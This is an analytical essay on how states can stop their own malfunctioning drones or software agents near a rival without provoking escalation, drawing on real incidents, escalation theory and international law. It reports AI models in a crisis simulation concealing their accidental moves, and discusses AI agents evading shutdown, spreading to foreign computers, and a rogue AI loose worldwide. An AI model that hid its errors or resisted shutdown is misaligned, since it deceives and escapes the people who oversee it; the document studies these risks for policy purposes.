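# Stopping a state's own malfunctioning autonomous system without appearing to attack

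## When a state's own machine goes wrong near a rival

Armed forces now operate aircraft, boats, missiles and computer programs that do part of their work without a person ordering each step. These machines sometimes fail near a rival state that has reason to fear them, and the state that owns the machine, the *owner state*, then has to stop it. Anything the owner state does to stop the machine, from sending a recall signal to firing a missile, is a *stopping act*. The quickest are to shoot the machine down, jam its radio, send a crewed aircraft after it, or enter the foreign computer network it has strayed into. The rival watching from across the border, the *observing state*, may mistake any of these for the start of an attack.

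Stray drones were a recurring problem in north-eastern Europe during 2026. NATO scrambled jets overnight on 11 November after at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). The jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and missed both times, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone. The Latvian military did not say where the intruder came from or what happened to it, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*. NATO jets had shot down a drone in August, and the authorities were still investigating its origin when AFP published *NATO jets shoot down drone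 over eastern Latvian airspace*. Ukrainian military drones also strayed into Finland and the Baltic states at other times that year. Russian electronic warfare may have pushed them off course, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *Маємо свої плани* (2026).

These cases are mild because the Baltic governments support Ukraine and have little reason to suspect it of attacking them. Two states that were shelling each other a month ago would interpret the same radar track with much more suspicion. Such machines will also become more common. A Pentagon memo has set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the US defence secretary proposed only two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

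### Autonomous systems, malfunctions and loss of control

The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, a central complaint in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 after the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review its definitions. Those definitions are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on how American forces may develop and use such weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, which makes it too narrow for border incidents, because an unarmed surveillance drone can cross a border and a software agent can stray into a foreign network. The wider term *autonomous system* covers any vehicle, weapon or software agent that chooses some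 of its actions, even just its route, without a human ordering each one.

A *malfunction* is behaviour that the owner state neither ordered nor wanted. The cause may be a broken part, a design flaw, conditions that the designers did not foresee, or outside interference. The Department of Defense's term "failure" is similarly broad, covering coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and enemy cyber-attack. Some writers define malfunction more narrowly. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes a malfunction from a case in which the software runs as written but does something that no commander would have wanted. The distinction matters to whoever has to repair the system, but it matters little to the neighbour, who in both cases finds an armed aircraft overhead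 that nobody meant to send.

In a case of misuse, someone in the owner state's forces gives an order that their government would have forbidden, and the machine carries it out. The remedy is to overrule that person. Hacking is harder to classify. If an outsider seizes the controls, the owner state still faces a malfunction, since it neither ordered nor wanted what follows, but the outsider did want it and could be a third party hoping the two neighbours will fight. In a deliberate probe, a state sends a working aircraft over the border to learn which radars switch on and how fast the jets arrive, then blames a faulty radio. From the ground on the far side, all of these can look identical for the first several minutes, and the possibility of a probe casts doubt on every honest report of a fault.

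*Loss of control* is the condition in which operators can no longer reliably direct, recall or switch off a system. It can occur without a malfunction, as when a drone loses its radio link but keeps flying its planned patrol. An operator who notices a malfunctioning aircraft drifting off course and steers it back still has control. The dangerous case is a malfunction combined with loss of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that writers seldom define control before discussing its loss. They base their own account on the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A dead radio link breaks that loop in two places, because the operators stop receiving data and their commands stop arriving. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is relative to who holds it and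 at what level. A drone crew may have lost control of the aircraft while their government still commands its air defences and other forces and can still telephone the rival.

### Why autonomy sharpens an old problem

Governments have always had imperfect control over distant forces. CNAS cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their negotiators had made peace. Autonomy makes this problem worse in several ways.

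Militaries want systems that carry on without a communication link, since an enemy will try to jam it. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could adjust their flight path even after losing the pilot's signal. Just Security also describes the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike), which can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved. A malfunctioning system with this ability can also carry on when its own side cannot reach it to recall it. A Department of Defense directive requires that personnel be able to disengage or deactivate AI-equipped systems that show unintended behaviour, but an order to deactivate has to reach the machine. A rule stored on board needs no link. The directive includes one, under which a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended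 time and area must break it off or ask for further instructions. That rule covers only attacks, though, and a lost aircraft can do a lot of diplomatic damage just by flying.

Speed is the second difficulty. Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", meaning combat so fast that people can no longer follow it and must leave decisions to machines. CNAS worries that small errors could then grow into catastrophes before anyone intervenes, which is reasonable, particularly if the observing state has also automated its air defences. But a slow drone near a border can also cause a crisis, because people need time to notice the fault, confirm it, wake a superior and find an interpreter.

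An air-defence officer tracking an autonomous aircraft also cannot see the code that directs it or tell whether anyone wanted it to go there. A crew could answer the radio and understand an instruction such as "defend our claims but don't start a war", which CNAS doubted that the AI systems of 2021 could follow. If the intruder is uncrewed, the observing state may not know whether its course is a message from a government or a software error.

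### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, says a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope grows past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. Besides deliberate escalation, the study describes two kinds that nobody chooses.

*Accidental escalation* follows from an event that no one intended. In one of RAND's examples, a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake on 24 August 1940. The British raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin bombing British cities systematically. Another example is straying over a boundary.

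*Inadvertent escalation* begins when one side acts deliberately but fails to see how the other will interpret the act. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and their leaders dismissed the possibility that this would bring China into the war. China intervened, and two more years of fighting followed. China had tried to give warning, but too subtly for Washington to notice. For decades historians thought that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked the intervention. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

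Sources use "inadvertent escalation" differently. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop convened by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, applies the term to leaders or operators who make matters worse by using AI inappropriately. RAND's sense is more useful for border incidents because it focuses on how the other side interprets an act. It also leads to different remedies. Reliable equipment, sound procedures and well-trained crews make accidents rarer but do not help with a misreading, for which, according to RAND, the adversary needs to be enlightened rather than frightened. One kind of escalation can also set off the other. This can easily happen when a machine malfunctions near a border, because the neighbour may misread the deliberate effort to stop it.

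### The example: State A and State B

Suppose State A and State B have fought a war and now observe a ceasefire along an agreed line. State A patrols its own side with armed uncrewed aircraft. One of them, 20 km from the line, loses its link to the operators, turns, and flies towards State B at 180 km/h. At that speed, it will reach the line in 6 minutes 40 seconds.

| | State A (owner state) | State B (observing state) |
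|---|---|---|
| Knows or sees | The aircraft's type, weapons, last reported position and orders; that nobody in command sent it towards the line | A radar track with a position, speed and heading; perhaps the type of aircraft; whatever else State A has in the air |
| Does not know | Why the link failed; whether the onboard software will turn the aircraft round; whether it will release a weapon | That a link has failed at all; what the software will do next; what State A's commanders want |
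| Must decide | Whether to wait for the link, whether to use force against its own aircraft, and what to tell State B | Whether to wait, whether to shoot, how far to raise the alert, and whether to believe State A if it calls |

Waiting can resolve the problem, because radio links often recover and many uncrewed aircraft are programmed to fly home when the link drops. But the drone flies 3 km closer to the line every minute. Say State A's officers spend four minutes trying to restore contact, and then order a fighter, already airborne 30 km behind the drone, to shoot it down at close range. The drone is now 8 km from the line. At 900 km/h the fighter closes the gap in two and a half minutes and catches the drone 500 metres short of the line, which the fighter itself would cross two seconds later at that speed. State B's radar operators have meanwhile watched an armed drone approach with a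 fast jet racing up behind it, and could reasonably conclude that the two aircraft are attacking together.

So State A can cause a crisis whether or not it acts. If it does nothing, an armed aircraft accidentally enters State B's territory, and State B may ask why nobody tried to prevent it. If it sends the fighter, it risks State B mistaking the move for an attack. Sending the fighter earlier, say at the second minute, would leave more room before the line, but it would mean using force on an aircraft that might have turned round by itself.

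Telling State B what has happened takes less time than an interception, but it means admitting a weakness to an enemy, which RAND notes states can find risky. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which frontier AI models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The experimenters privately told the model that its own move had been an accident and prompted it to consider saying so. No model ever told its opponent that the move was unintended, and the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. This is weak evidence about how generals and presidents would behave, but it bears more directly on any government thinking of using such a model for advice in a crisis.

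The outcome may be less bad than the arithmetic suggests. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back after an incident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down one of its spy planes. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and no war between the United States and Iran followed. These cases are only partly reassuring, because the leaders had time to think about their reply, whereas State B must decide whether to shoot within the 400 seconds, and the decision will quite possibly fall to an officer on duty. Full-scale war is unlikely, but a dead pilot, a retaliatory strike or a broken ceasefire seems much more likely.

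### Confidence-building measures

States try to reduce dangers of this sort through *confidence-building measures*, which are agreed practices that make military behaviour easier to read and so make a war that neither side wants less likely. In a 2021 study, CNAS sorts them into sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, setting "rules of the road" for forces that meet, and limiting what forces may do or how ready they may be. Unlike arms control, they don't require anyone to give up a weapon. The idea took hold after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and a European security conference in Helsinki made confidence-building measures a formal concept in 1975. Shoker and colleagues add that such measures are often voluntary and easy to modify, which suits governments that distrust each other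 too much for a treaty. In the example, State A and State B might have agreed beforehand on a channel for reporting a lost aircraft and on how an interceptor should approach the line. CNAS has proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along such lines. The record is mixed. India and China had several such measures for their disputed border, but their troops still fought there in 2020. Even then, both sides mostly kept to earlier agreements and left their firearms unused, which probably saved lives.

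## Ways of stopping the machine and how each looks from the other side

State A's officers tried the radio and then sent a fighter. They could also have jammed the drone, fired on it after it crossed the line, gone to fetch the wreck, or asked State B to shoot it down. Each option depends on different equipment still working and looks different on State B's screens.

State B probably can't see the most important fact, which is that the drone's pilot has lost control. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of how the United States and China might manage encounters between uncrewed craft, a rival can usually check a craft's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons, if someone gets close enough to look. It probably can't check whether a human is steering, how the craft will respond to an attack, or even which state owns it. State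 B therefore has to infer the fault, and State A's efforts to stop the drone are a large part of the evidence. CNAS recommends creating some way to indicate loss of control, which would help if the drone could still transmit the signal and State B believed it.

### Commands and jamming

The gentlest way to stop the drone is to command it to turn back, land or self-destruct. This works only if the drone still receives the command, its software still acts on it, and the engine and control surfaces respond. Self-destruction also requires a charge, or some other means of bringing the aircraft down, that the designers fitted beforehand. State B may pick up some encrypted radio traffic, but mostly it sees the result. A drone that turns for home looks as if somebody has corrected a navigation error. It could equally be a spy flight that has finished its work, but it is leaving, so State B has little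 reason to shoot. Self-destruction is more ambiguous, because State B could mistake a flash and falling debris near the line for a weapon going off.

Commands cannot reach a system whose control link has failed. In September 2017 an American crew lost control of an MQ-1B Predator about 16 hours into a mission. *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (Aviation Today, 2019) reports that Air Force investigators blamed a lost satellite link and an inability to restore it for "unknown reasons", and that 16 months later the service still did not know where the aircraft was. The Air Force could not have told a neighbouring government whether the Predator was in its territory. A stored instruction to fly home works without the link, provided that the drone's navigation still works.

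Jamming one's own drone makes sense if a hijacker is steering it, because jamming cuts the hijacker off, or if a false signal is preventing the return-home routine from starting. It requires a transmitter that is strong and close enough, and a drone that responds predictably to lost signals. State A's drone has already lost its link, so jamming that link would only block the operators' attempts to reconnect. Jamming satellite navigation could be worse, because a drone that cannot fix its position may be unable to find its way home and may hold its heading, which in this case is toward State B.

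State B experiences jamming as trouble with its own equipment, because radio interference crosses borders. CNAS points out that in missile-age naval warfare the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, and that Chinese doctrine emphasises a sudden attack to seize dominance in the air and over information. An officer trained to expect such an attack could mistake jamming for the start of one. CNAS also recommends that Washington and Beijing agree to avoid blinding uncrewed craft's navigation sensors and control links. State A could break such an agreement while trying to stop its own drone, and if the jamming made State B's patrol drones lose their way, both states would have malfunctioning drones to deal with.

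### Shooting it down over friendly ground

A missile can stop a drone even when the drone's radio, software and navigation have all failed. State A needs a weapon within range, a reliable track to aim by, an officer with authority to fire, and somewhere safe for the wreckage to fall. State B sees a jet or a missile heading towards the drone, and quite possibly towards State B as well. If the drone's track ends on State A's side, State B has good evidence that State A wanted it stopped, since attackers rarely shoot down their own aircraft. But State B gets this evidence only after the drone is shot down, and until then the jet could be an escort.

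The United States destroyed one of its own drones on 13 September 2009. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, was on a combat mission over Afghanistan when its pilot, at a base in the United States, lost the satellite link. Chivers, Gall and colleagues describe what followed in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, using leaked military reports. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control while the Reaper, equipped with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs, flew on towards Tajikistan. As a last resort, commanders ordered an F-15E fighter to shoot it down. Controllers chose an unpopulated area of northern Afghanistan for the shootdown, and the fighter's missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The satellite link then came back, too late to save the $13 million aircraft, and the controllers steered it into a remote mountainside.

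The US Air Force's downing of an out-of-control Reaper over northern Afghanistan was the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the order to fire came only after the operators had exhausted all other options. He would not speculate about the cause when Harwood asked him for *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*.

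Tajikistan, the observing state, had little reason to fear an American attack. The Americans were operating freely in Afghan airspace, and both the shot and the crash happened inside Afghanistan. They also seem to have had time to act, because if the link failed over southern Afghanistan, as Chivers and colleagues write, the Reaper had several hundred kilometres to fly before it reached the border. A short public statement by the U.S. Air Force, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, disclosed the loss of control and the course out of Afghan airspace, and said there were no reports of civilian injuries. It referred to the shootdown only as "proactive measures" and did not name Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) noted that a fuller account emerged nearly a year later, through the leak. Disclosure after the event was probably enough for a neighbour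 on good terms with Washington, but a hostile one would have wanted to hear about the drone while it was still in the air.

The controllers regained their link to the Reaper after the missile hit it. Had commanders waited, the controllers might have turned it round, or it might have entered Tajikistan with the link still down, and nobody could have known which. A suspicious observer would also have seen an apparently helpless aircraft begin to manoeuvre, and might have concluded that somebody had been flying it all along. The missile stopped the engine, but the controllers could still steer the aircraft. A long-winged drone can glide a long way without power, so a similar hit close to a border might not stop it from crossing.

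### Firing across the line

Once the drone has crossed the border, State A can still fire at it from its own side or send the fighter after it. Either may be unlawful, whatever the motive. State A also has to track the drone over foreign ground, where its radar coverage may be worse. State B sees a missile or an armed jet entering its airspace, and for some seconds cannot tell whether the target is the drone or something underneath it. State B can hardly assume the action is innocent unless it already knows that the drone is a runaway.

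On 5 October 2024, Russia shot down its own drone over Ukrainian-held ground near Kostiantynivka, about 20 km from the front line. The drone was an S-70 Okhotnik, a combat aircraft as big as a fighter that weighs more than 20 tonnes. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes footage of two vapour trails, then a streak of smoke that left the rear aircraft and hit the one ahead. The rear aircraft was apparently a Russian Su-57 fighter, though Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the type from the video.

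Witnesses had a clear sky and soon had the wreckage, but the first reports were still wrong. Espreso's *Ukrainian forces down Russian aircraft in Kostiantynivka, Donetsk region* (2024) credited Ukraine with shooting down a Su-25, a crewed attack aircraft, while mentioning online suggestions that it was an S-70. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* also credited Ukraine. Observers who saw photographs of the wreck at first took it for a Su-25 too, then corrected themselves using the videos, as Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024) recounts. The correct version was circulating by that afternoon, which is quick for a news story but too slow for State B, which has 400 seconds.

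The watchers had good reason to assume an attack at first. Two vapour trails near the front usually mean that Russian jets are about to attack, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Jennings explains that the Okhotnik also normally works with the Su-57, flying ahead of it and sending back sensor data. An attempt to regain control of the drone can therefore look like a combat mission, because both put a fighter close behind it. The BBC suggested that the pilot may have been trying to re-establish contact before somebody decided to destroy the drone to keep it out of Ukrainian hands.

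Unnamed Russian officials told Russian news channels that the Okhotnik had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety. Photographs from the crash site showed part of a glide bomb. The bomb is strong evidence against a test flight but much weaker evidence against a malfunction, since armed aircraft on real missions also fail. Analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of the Okhotnik, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC published its account.

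Russia lost one of perhaps four prototypes, possibly the most advanced. If the aim was to deny Ukraine the drone, the shootdown only partly succeeded. Ukrainian investigators reached the wreckage quickly, and the Kyiv aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi judged from photographs alone that its stealth was limited, citing the round engine nozzle and the many rivets. A local official told Ukrainian media that falling debris damaged several houses but hurt nobody.

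The incident caused no visible escalation, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting at full scale, so it is weak evidence of what would happen between states at peace. During a ceasefire, a combat drone carrying a bomb and a fighter launching a missile 20 km beyond the line would look very much like a resumption of the war. A later explanation from unnamed officials would not help much.

### Fetching the wreck, or asking State B to shoot

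A drone that comes down in State B may still carry live weapons or secret equipment, and State A may want to send a team to recover it. Chivers and colleagues report that after some crashes in Afghanistan, American forces went on risky missions to retrieve drones before the Taliban could take the weapons. To do this across a border, State A has to know where the wreck is and get people in and out alive. State B sees soldiers or low-flying helicopters crossing its border, perhaps at night, which looks like a raid. Explaining the purpose may not help much, because a state that had sent the drone as a deliberate probe would be just as anxious to recover it before anyone examined its memory.

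Asking State B to destroy the drone resembles an attack less than anything else State A could do after a failed recall. Governments may well leave it until last, though, because it means telling an enemy where the drone is, admitting failure and probably giving up the wreckage. It also requires a working channel, someone in State B who answers, coordinates that both sides understand, and State B air defences that can hit the drone.

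State B might suspect that the request to shoot is a trick. CNAS describes how a state can provoke a reaction from a rival's uncrewed craft to study its programming or its operators' training. A request to shoot could similarly reveal which radars State B switches on and which battery fires, or it could distract from a second aircraft. This suspicion is reasonable, but it probably shouldn't decide the matter, because State B would likely shoot at an armed intruder anyway. The request also gives State B State A's consent, which removes one of its main reasons to hesitate, the fear that State A will treat the shot as an act of war.

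| Stopping act | What must still work | What State B sees | Innocent reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall or self-destruct command | Radio link, onboard software, flight controls; for self-destruction, a device fitted beforehand | Radio traffic; the drone turns back or explodes | State A has corrected an error | A probe has finished, or a weapon has gone off |
| Jamming or cutting navigation signals | A jammer in range; a drone that responds predictably to lost signals | Interference with State B's own radios and navigation | State A is cutting off a hijacker or forcing the drone home | State A is blinding State B before an attack |
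| Shooting it down over State A's territory | A weapon in range, a good track, authority to fire, room for wreckage | A jet or missile approaching the line; then the drone's track ends | State A is destroying a runaway | The jet is escorting the drone |
| Firing across the line | The same, plus a track over foreign ground | A missile or armed jet entering State B's airspace | State A is still chasing its runaway | An attack has begun |
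| Sending a recovery team | A known crash site; a safe way in and out | Helicopters or soldiers crossing the line | State A wants its weapons and secrets back | A raid, or the removal of evidence |
| Asking State B to destroy it | A channel, someone to answer, an accurate position, capable air defences | A call, and a radar track that matches it | State A has lost control and consents to the shot | A trick to expose radars or distract from another attack |

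### State A's 6 minutes 40 seconds

Trying to recall the drone has almost no downside for State A, so the operators should start at once and keep trying. Jamming does little when the link is already dead. Firing across the line and sending a recovery team matter only after the drone has crossed. For the first 400 seconds, then, State A's real choices are the fighter and the telephone, and it can use both.

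The fighter has less time than the drone's distance from the border suggests, because wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls. In the earlier version of the example, State A waited four minutes and intercepted the drone 500 metres short of the border. If the drone was flying at 3,000 metres when the missile broke it apart, the pieces would take roughly 25 seconds to fall. With an initial forward speed of 50 metres a second, they could travel up to about 1.2 km. Air resistance would shorten that distance, but some pieces could still land in State B.

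The fighter needs even more room. At 900 km/h, a turn at twice the force of gravity carries it about 3.7 km forward before it is flying parallel to the line. To stay on its own side without turning harder, it must reach the drone at least 3.7 km short of the line. The drone reaches that point after about 5 minutes 26 seconds. If the fighter is 30 km behind when the order comes, it takes two and a half minutes to catch up, so State A must give the order by 2 minutes 56 seconds, more than a minute earlier than the officers in the example gave it.

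Chin and colleagues say that an actor needs enough reaction time and reach, among other things, to be in control. After 2 minutes 56 seconds, State A still has a working radar, a pilot and a missile, but it can no longer use them without sending the fighter over the line or turning it hard at the last moment. An order at two minutes would leave more room, since the fighter would reach the drone 6.5 km short of the line. But a drone that glides 10 metres forward for each metre it descends could cover 30 km from a height of 3,000 metres, so a hit that only stops the engine, as in the Reaper's case, could leave an unpowered drone still gliding toward the line.

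The direction of the fighter's approach also matters. A fighter coming up from behind fires towards State B, and a missile that misses keeps going that way. A fighter that approaches from the side, flying parallel to the line, looks less like an escort and fires in a safer direction. State A can choose this approach only if it has a fighter in the right place, which depends partly on where it keeps its patrols.

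State A can also call State B. If it calls by the end of the first minute, when the drone is still 17 km away, and the message takes two minutes to reach an officer who can act, State B learns of the fault at the three-minute mark. The drone then has 11 km to go, and the latest moment the fighter can set off has just passed. State B can watch the fighter do what State A said it would do, and if the fighter misses, State B already has permission to shoot. The drawback is that State A has to call before it knows whether the drone will recover by itself, so some calls will prove unnecessary. An unnecessary call is embarrassing, but much easier to repair than a shootdown that State B has misread.

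### Software agents on foreign computers

A software agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing its own steps, such as running code or logging in to other systems. Suppose State A builds one to look for weaknesses in its own networks, and the agent spreads to computers at a port in State B. There is no radar track or line on a map, and nobody can shoot the agent down.

State A can act at once on whatever it owns. It can switch off the servers that direct the agent, cancel its passwords and digital keys, and stop paying for its computing power. If the agent relies on an AI model run by a company, the company can cut off access. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, which effectively disabled them for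 every customer. The suspension was prompted by government policy rather than a malfunction, but it shows that a cut-off can affect more users than it is meant to cover. From State B's side, a cut-off looks like suspicious connections going quiet. State B might suspect that the intruders have got what they came for, but it would see no new intrusion.

The cut-off works only if the agent depends on something State A controls. Csernatoni and Pawlak list abilities that can turn an agent into a persistent actor online, including setting up its own infrastructure, coordinating several copies, acquiring money and computing power, and evading shutdown. A copy that runs entirely on the port's computers will keep running after State A switches off everything at home. It will then stop only if the port or its government removes it, or if State A breaks into those computers to remove it.

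Breaking into the port's systems to remove the agent is the software equivalent of firing across the line. The port's security staff would find an unauthorised user from State A stopping programs and deleting files, which could be a clean-up, sabotage or the destruction of evidence. A break-in is harder to interpret than a missile, which is gone in seconds, because the intruder may leave something behind. State B would have to search its systems before it could feel safe. If the port removes the agent itself, State B doesn't face a second intrusion. But State A must then explain how to recognise the agent and perhaps how it got in, which could reveal a weakness that its intelligence services would rather keep secret.

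In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do in a far worse emergency, in which a hostile AI had spread across the world's computers and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer considered three options, choosing only measures that might work worldwide, on short notice and without other countries' help. All three had serious side effects.

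The most violent way to stop the machine is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. As a rough illustration, Vermeer says that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and this might include the large data centres that are the most likely targets. The damage to electricity supplies could be enormous. Unless the state communicated beforehand and credibly signalled its intent, the detonations would look to other countries exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Vermeer warns that this would invite retaliation from adversaries and even partners.

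The second option, shutting down the global internet, would disrupt finance, public safety and military functions. It might fail unless other countries consented in time, because much of the infrastructure is abroad and the network has many alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

A third option is to release specialised AI tools that spread from computer to computer and either use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or hunt down its copies. Vermeer rates this as relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. Such a tool would need advanced hacking abilities, and its makers could lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it obedient might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. A foreign government would then find a second self-spreading American program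 in its networks, this one released deliberately, and would have to decide whether to believe the United States' explanation.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments need to coordinate and plan before a crisis, which could allow rapid local and national responses. The study's scenario is much more extreme than a stray agent in a port, and the study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would often be the sensible choice. The case for coordination is, if anything, stronger in the smaller emergency, because the host can unplug a few machines that an outsider could reach only by breaking in.

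Cooperation of that kind may be hard to get in time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times at RAND. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, responding to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw no way to do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players also doubted that the government could shut down selected robots and control systems quickly, because it would need help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign.

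About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the rest were current or former officials, so the exercises are better evidence about the dilemma than about how a real government would resolve it. The players did not learn that AI agents were responsible until the second half, when a week had passed in the scenario.

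## Attributing a malfunction to a state and to an intention

The players in RAND's exercise could not settle on a response to the Los Angeles attack until they knew who was behind it. People use the word *attribution* for three parts of that question: which state the system belongs to, whether international law treats its conduct as a state's own, and whether anyone meant it to happen.

Suppose State A's air force has borrowed its patrol drone from an ally, State C, and a software fault sends the drone across the line. State B's pilots photograph State C's markings on the tail. State C does own the drone, but the drone's conduct is legally attributable to State A because State A's crew launched it on State A's patrol. Nobody intended the crossing. If a lieutenant in State A, angry about the ceasefire, had instead secretly entered a route across the line, State C would still own the drone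 and State A would still be legally responsible for it. The lieutenant would have intended the crossing, but State A's government would not.

A government that has answered one of these questions can easily assume it has answered them all. State B might conclude from State C's markings that State C has joined the war. Establishing who owns a system can also take time, as it did with the drone that NATO jets shot down over Latvia in August 2026.

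### The 2001 rules

The legal question has the most developed rules, set out in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The Commission treats these conditions as separate, so showing that a drone's flight was State A's conduct doesn't show that the flight was unlawful.

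States do not answer for everything that their citizens and companies do. Five of the articles matter most for a malfunction near a border.

| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | What the state's organs do, at any rank and in any branch | An air force crew launches a patrol drone |
| 5 | What other bodies do while using governmental powers that the law gives them | A company with legal power to inspect fishing boats sends out its patrol vessel |
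| 7 | What those organs and bodies do in an official capacity when they exceed their authority or disobey orders | The lieutenant types in a forbidden route |
| 8 | What private people do on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A survey firm sends its boat where the navy tells it to |
| 11 | Private conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A minister claims a company's stray software as a government operation |

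### A drone, a contractor's boat and a company's AI agent

State A's patrol drone is the simplest case. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so Article 4 covers the crew who launched it, and Article 7 covers the lieutenant. State A could avoid responsibility only by showing that the lieutenant's act had no connection with official duties, which would be hard to show for someone sitting at a military control station. The rule may be stricter in an armed conflict, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes each side responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that some commentators extend this to what soldiers do as private individuals.

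Suppose a company runs an uncrewed patrol boat under contract to State A, and a navigation fault takes the boat into State B's waters. If State A's law empowers the company to stop and inspect fishing boats, Article 5 applies while the boat is doing that work, and State B need not show that anyone in government was controlling it. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct but whose ticket sales do not. So if the boat was mapping the seabed for a cable firm at the time, State A can argue that the trip was private business.

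Without such a law, State B has to rely on Article 8, and courts disagree about how much control that article requires. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, describes two tests, both from cases about armed groups. In its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, the International Court of Justice required *effective control*, meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted *overall control*, which a state has if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions. Zigane prefers the looser test where AI is involved, because it is hard to prove that a state ordered a particular violation. This is even harder with a malfunction, which by definition nobody ordered, so State B would almost always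 fail the stricter test.

Article 7 does not fill the gap because, as Gaeta points out, it covers only those whose conduct Articles 4 to 6 already attribute to the state. The same malfunction in the same boat could therefore be attributable to State A or not, depending on a licensing law that State B's coastguard probably doesn't know.

The actions of a private company's AI agent are even harder to attribute to a state. Suppose a firm in State A sells an agent that finds and repairs weaknesses in its customers' software, and a copy gets into the port's computers in State B. The firm is not an organ of the state, has no governmental powers and takes no orders from officials. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". That is right about the firm's agent but too broad as a general rule, because the actions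 of an agent launched by State A's own cyber command would be attributable to State A.

State A could still become responsible for the firm's accident under Article 11 by adopting the conduct as its own. A minister who wants to avoid looking careless might be tempted to hint that the intrusion was a deliberate show of strength, and that could amount to adoption. Warning State B that a firm in State A has lost control of its agent should not count as adoption, because it only acknowledges the facts.

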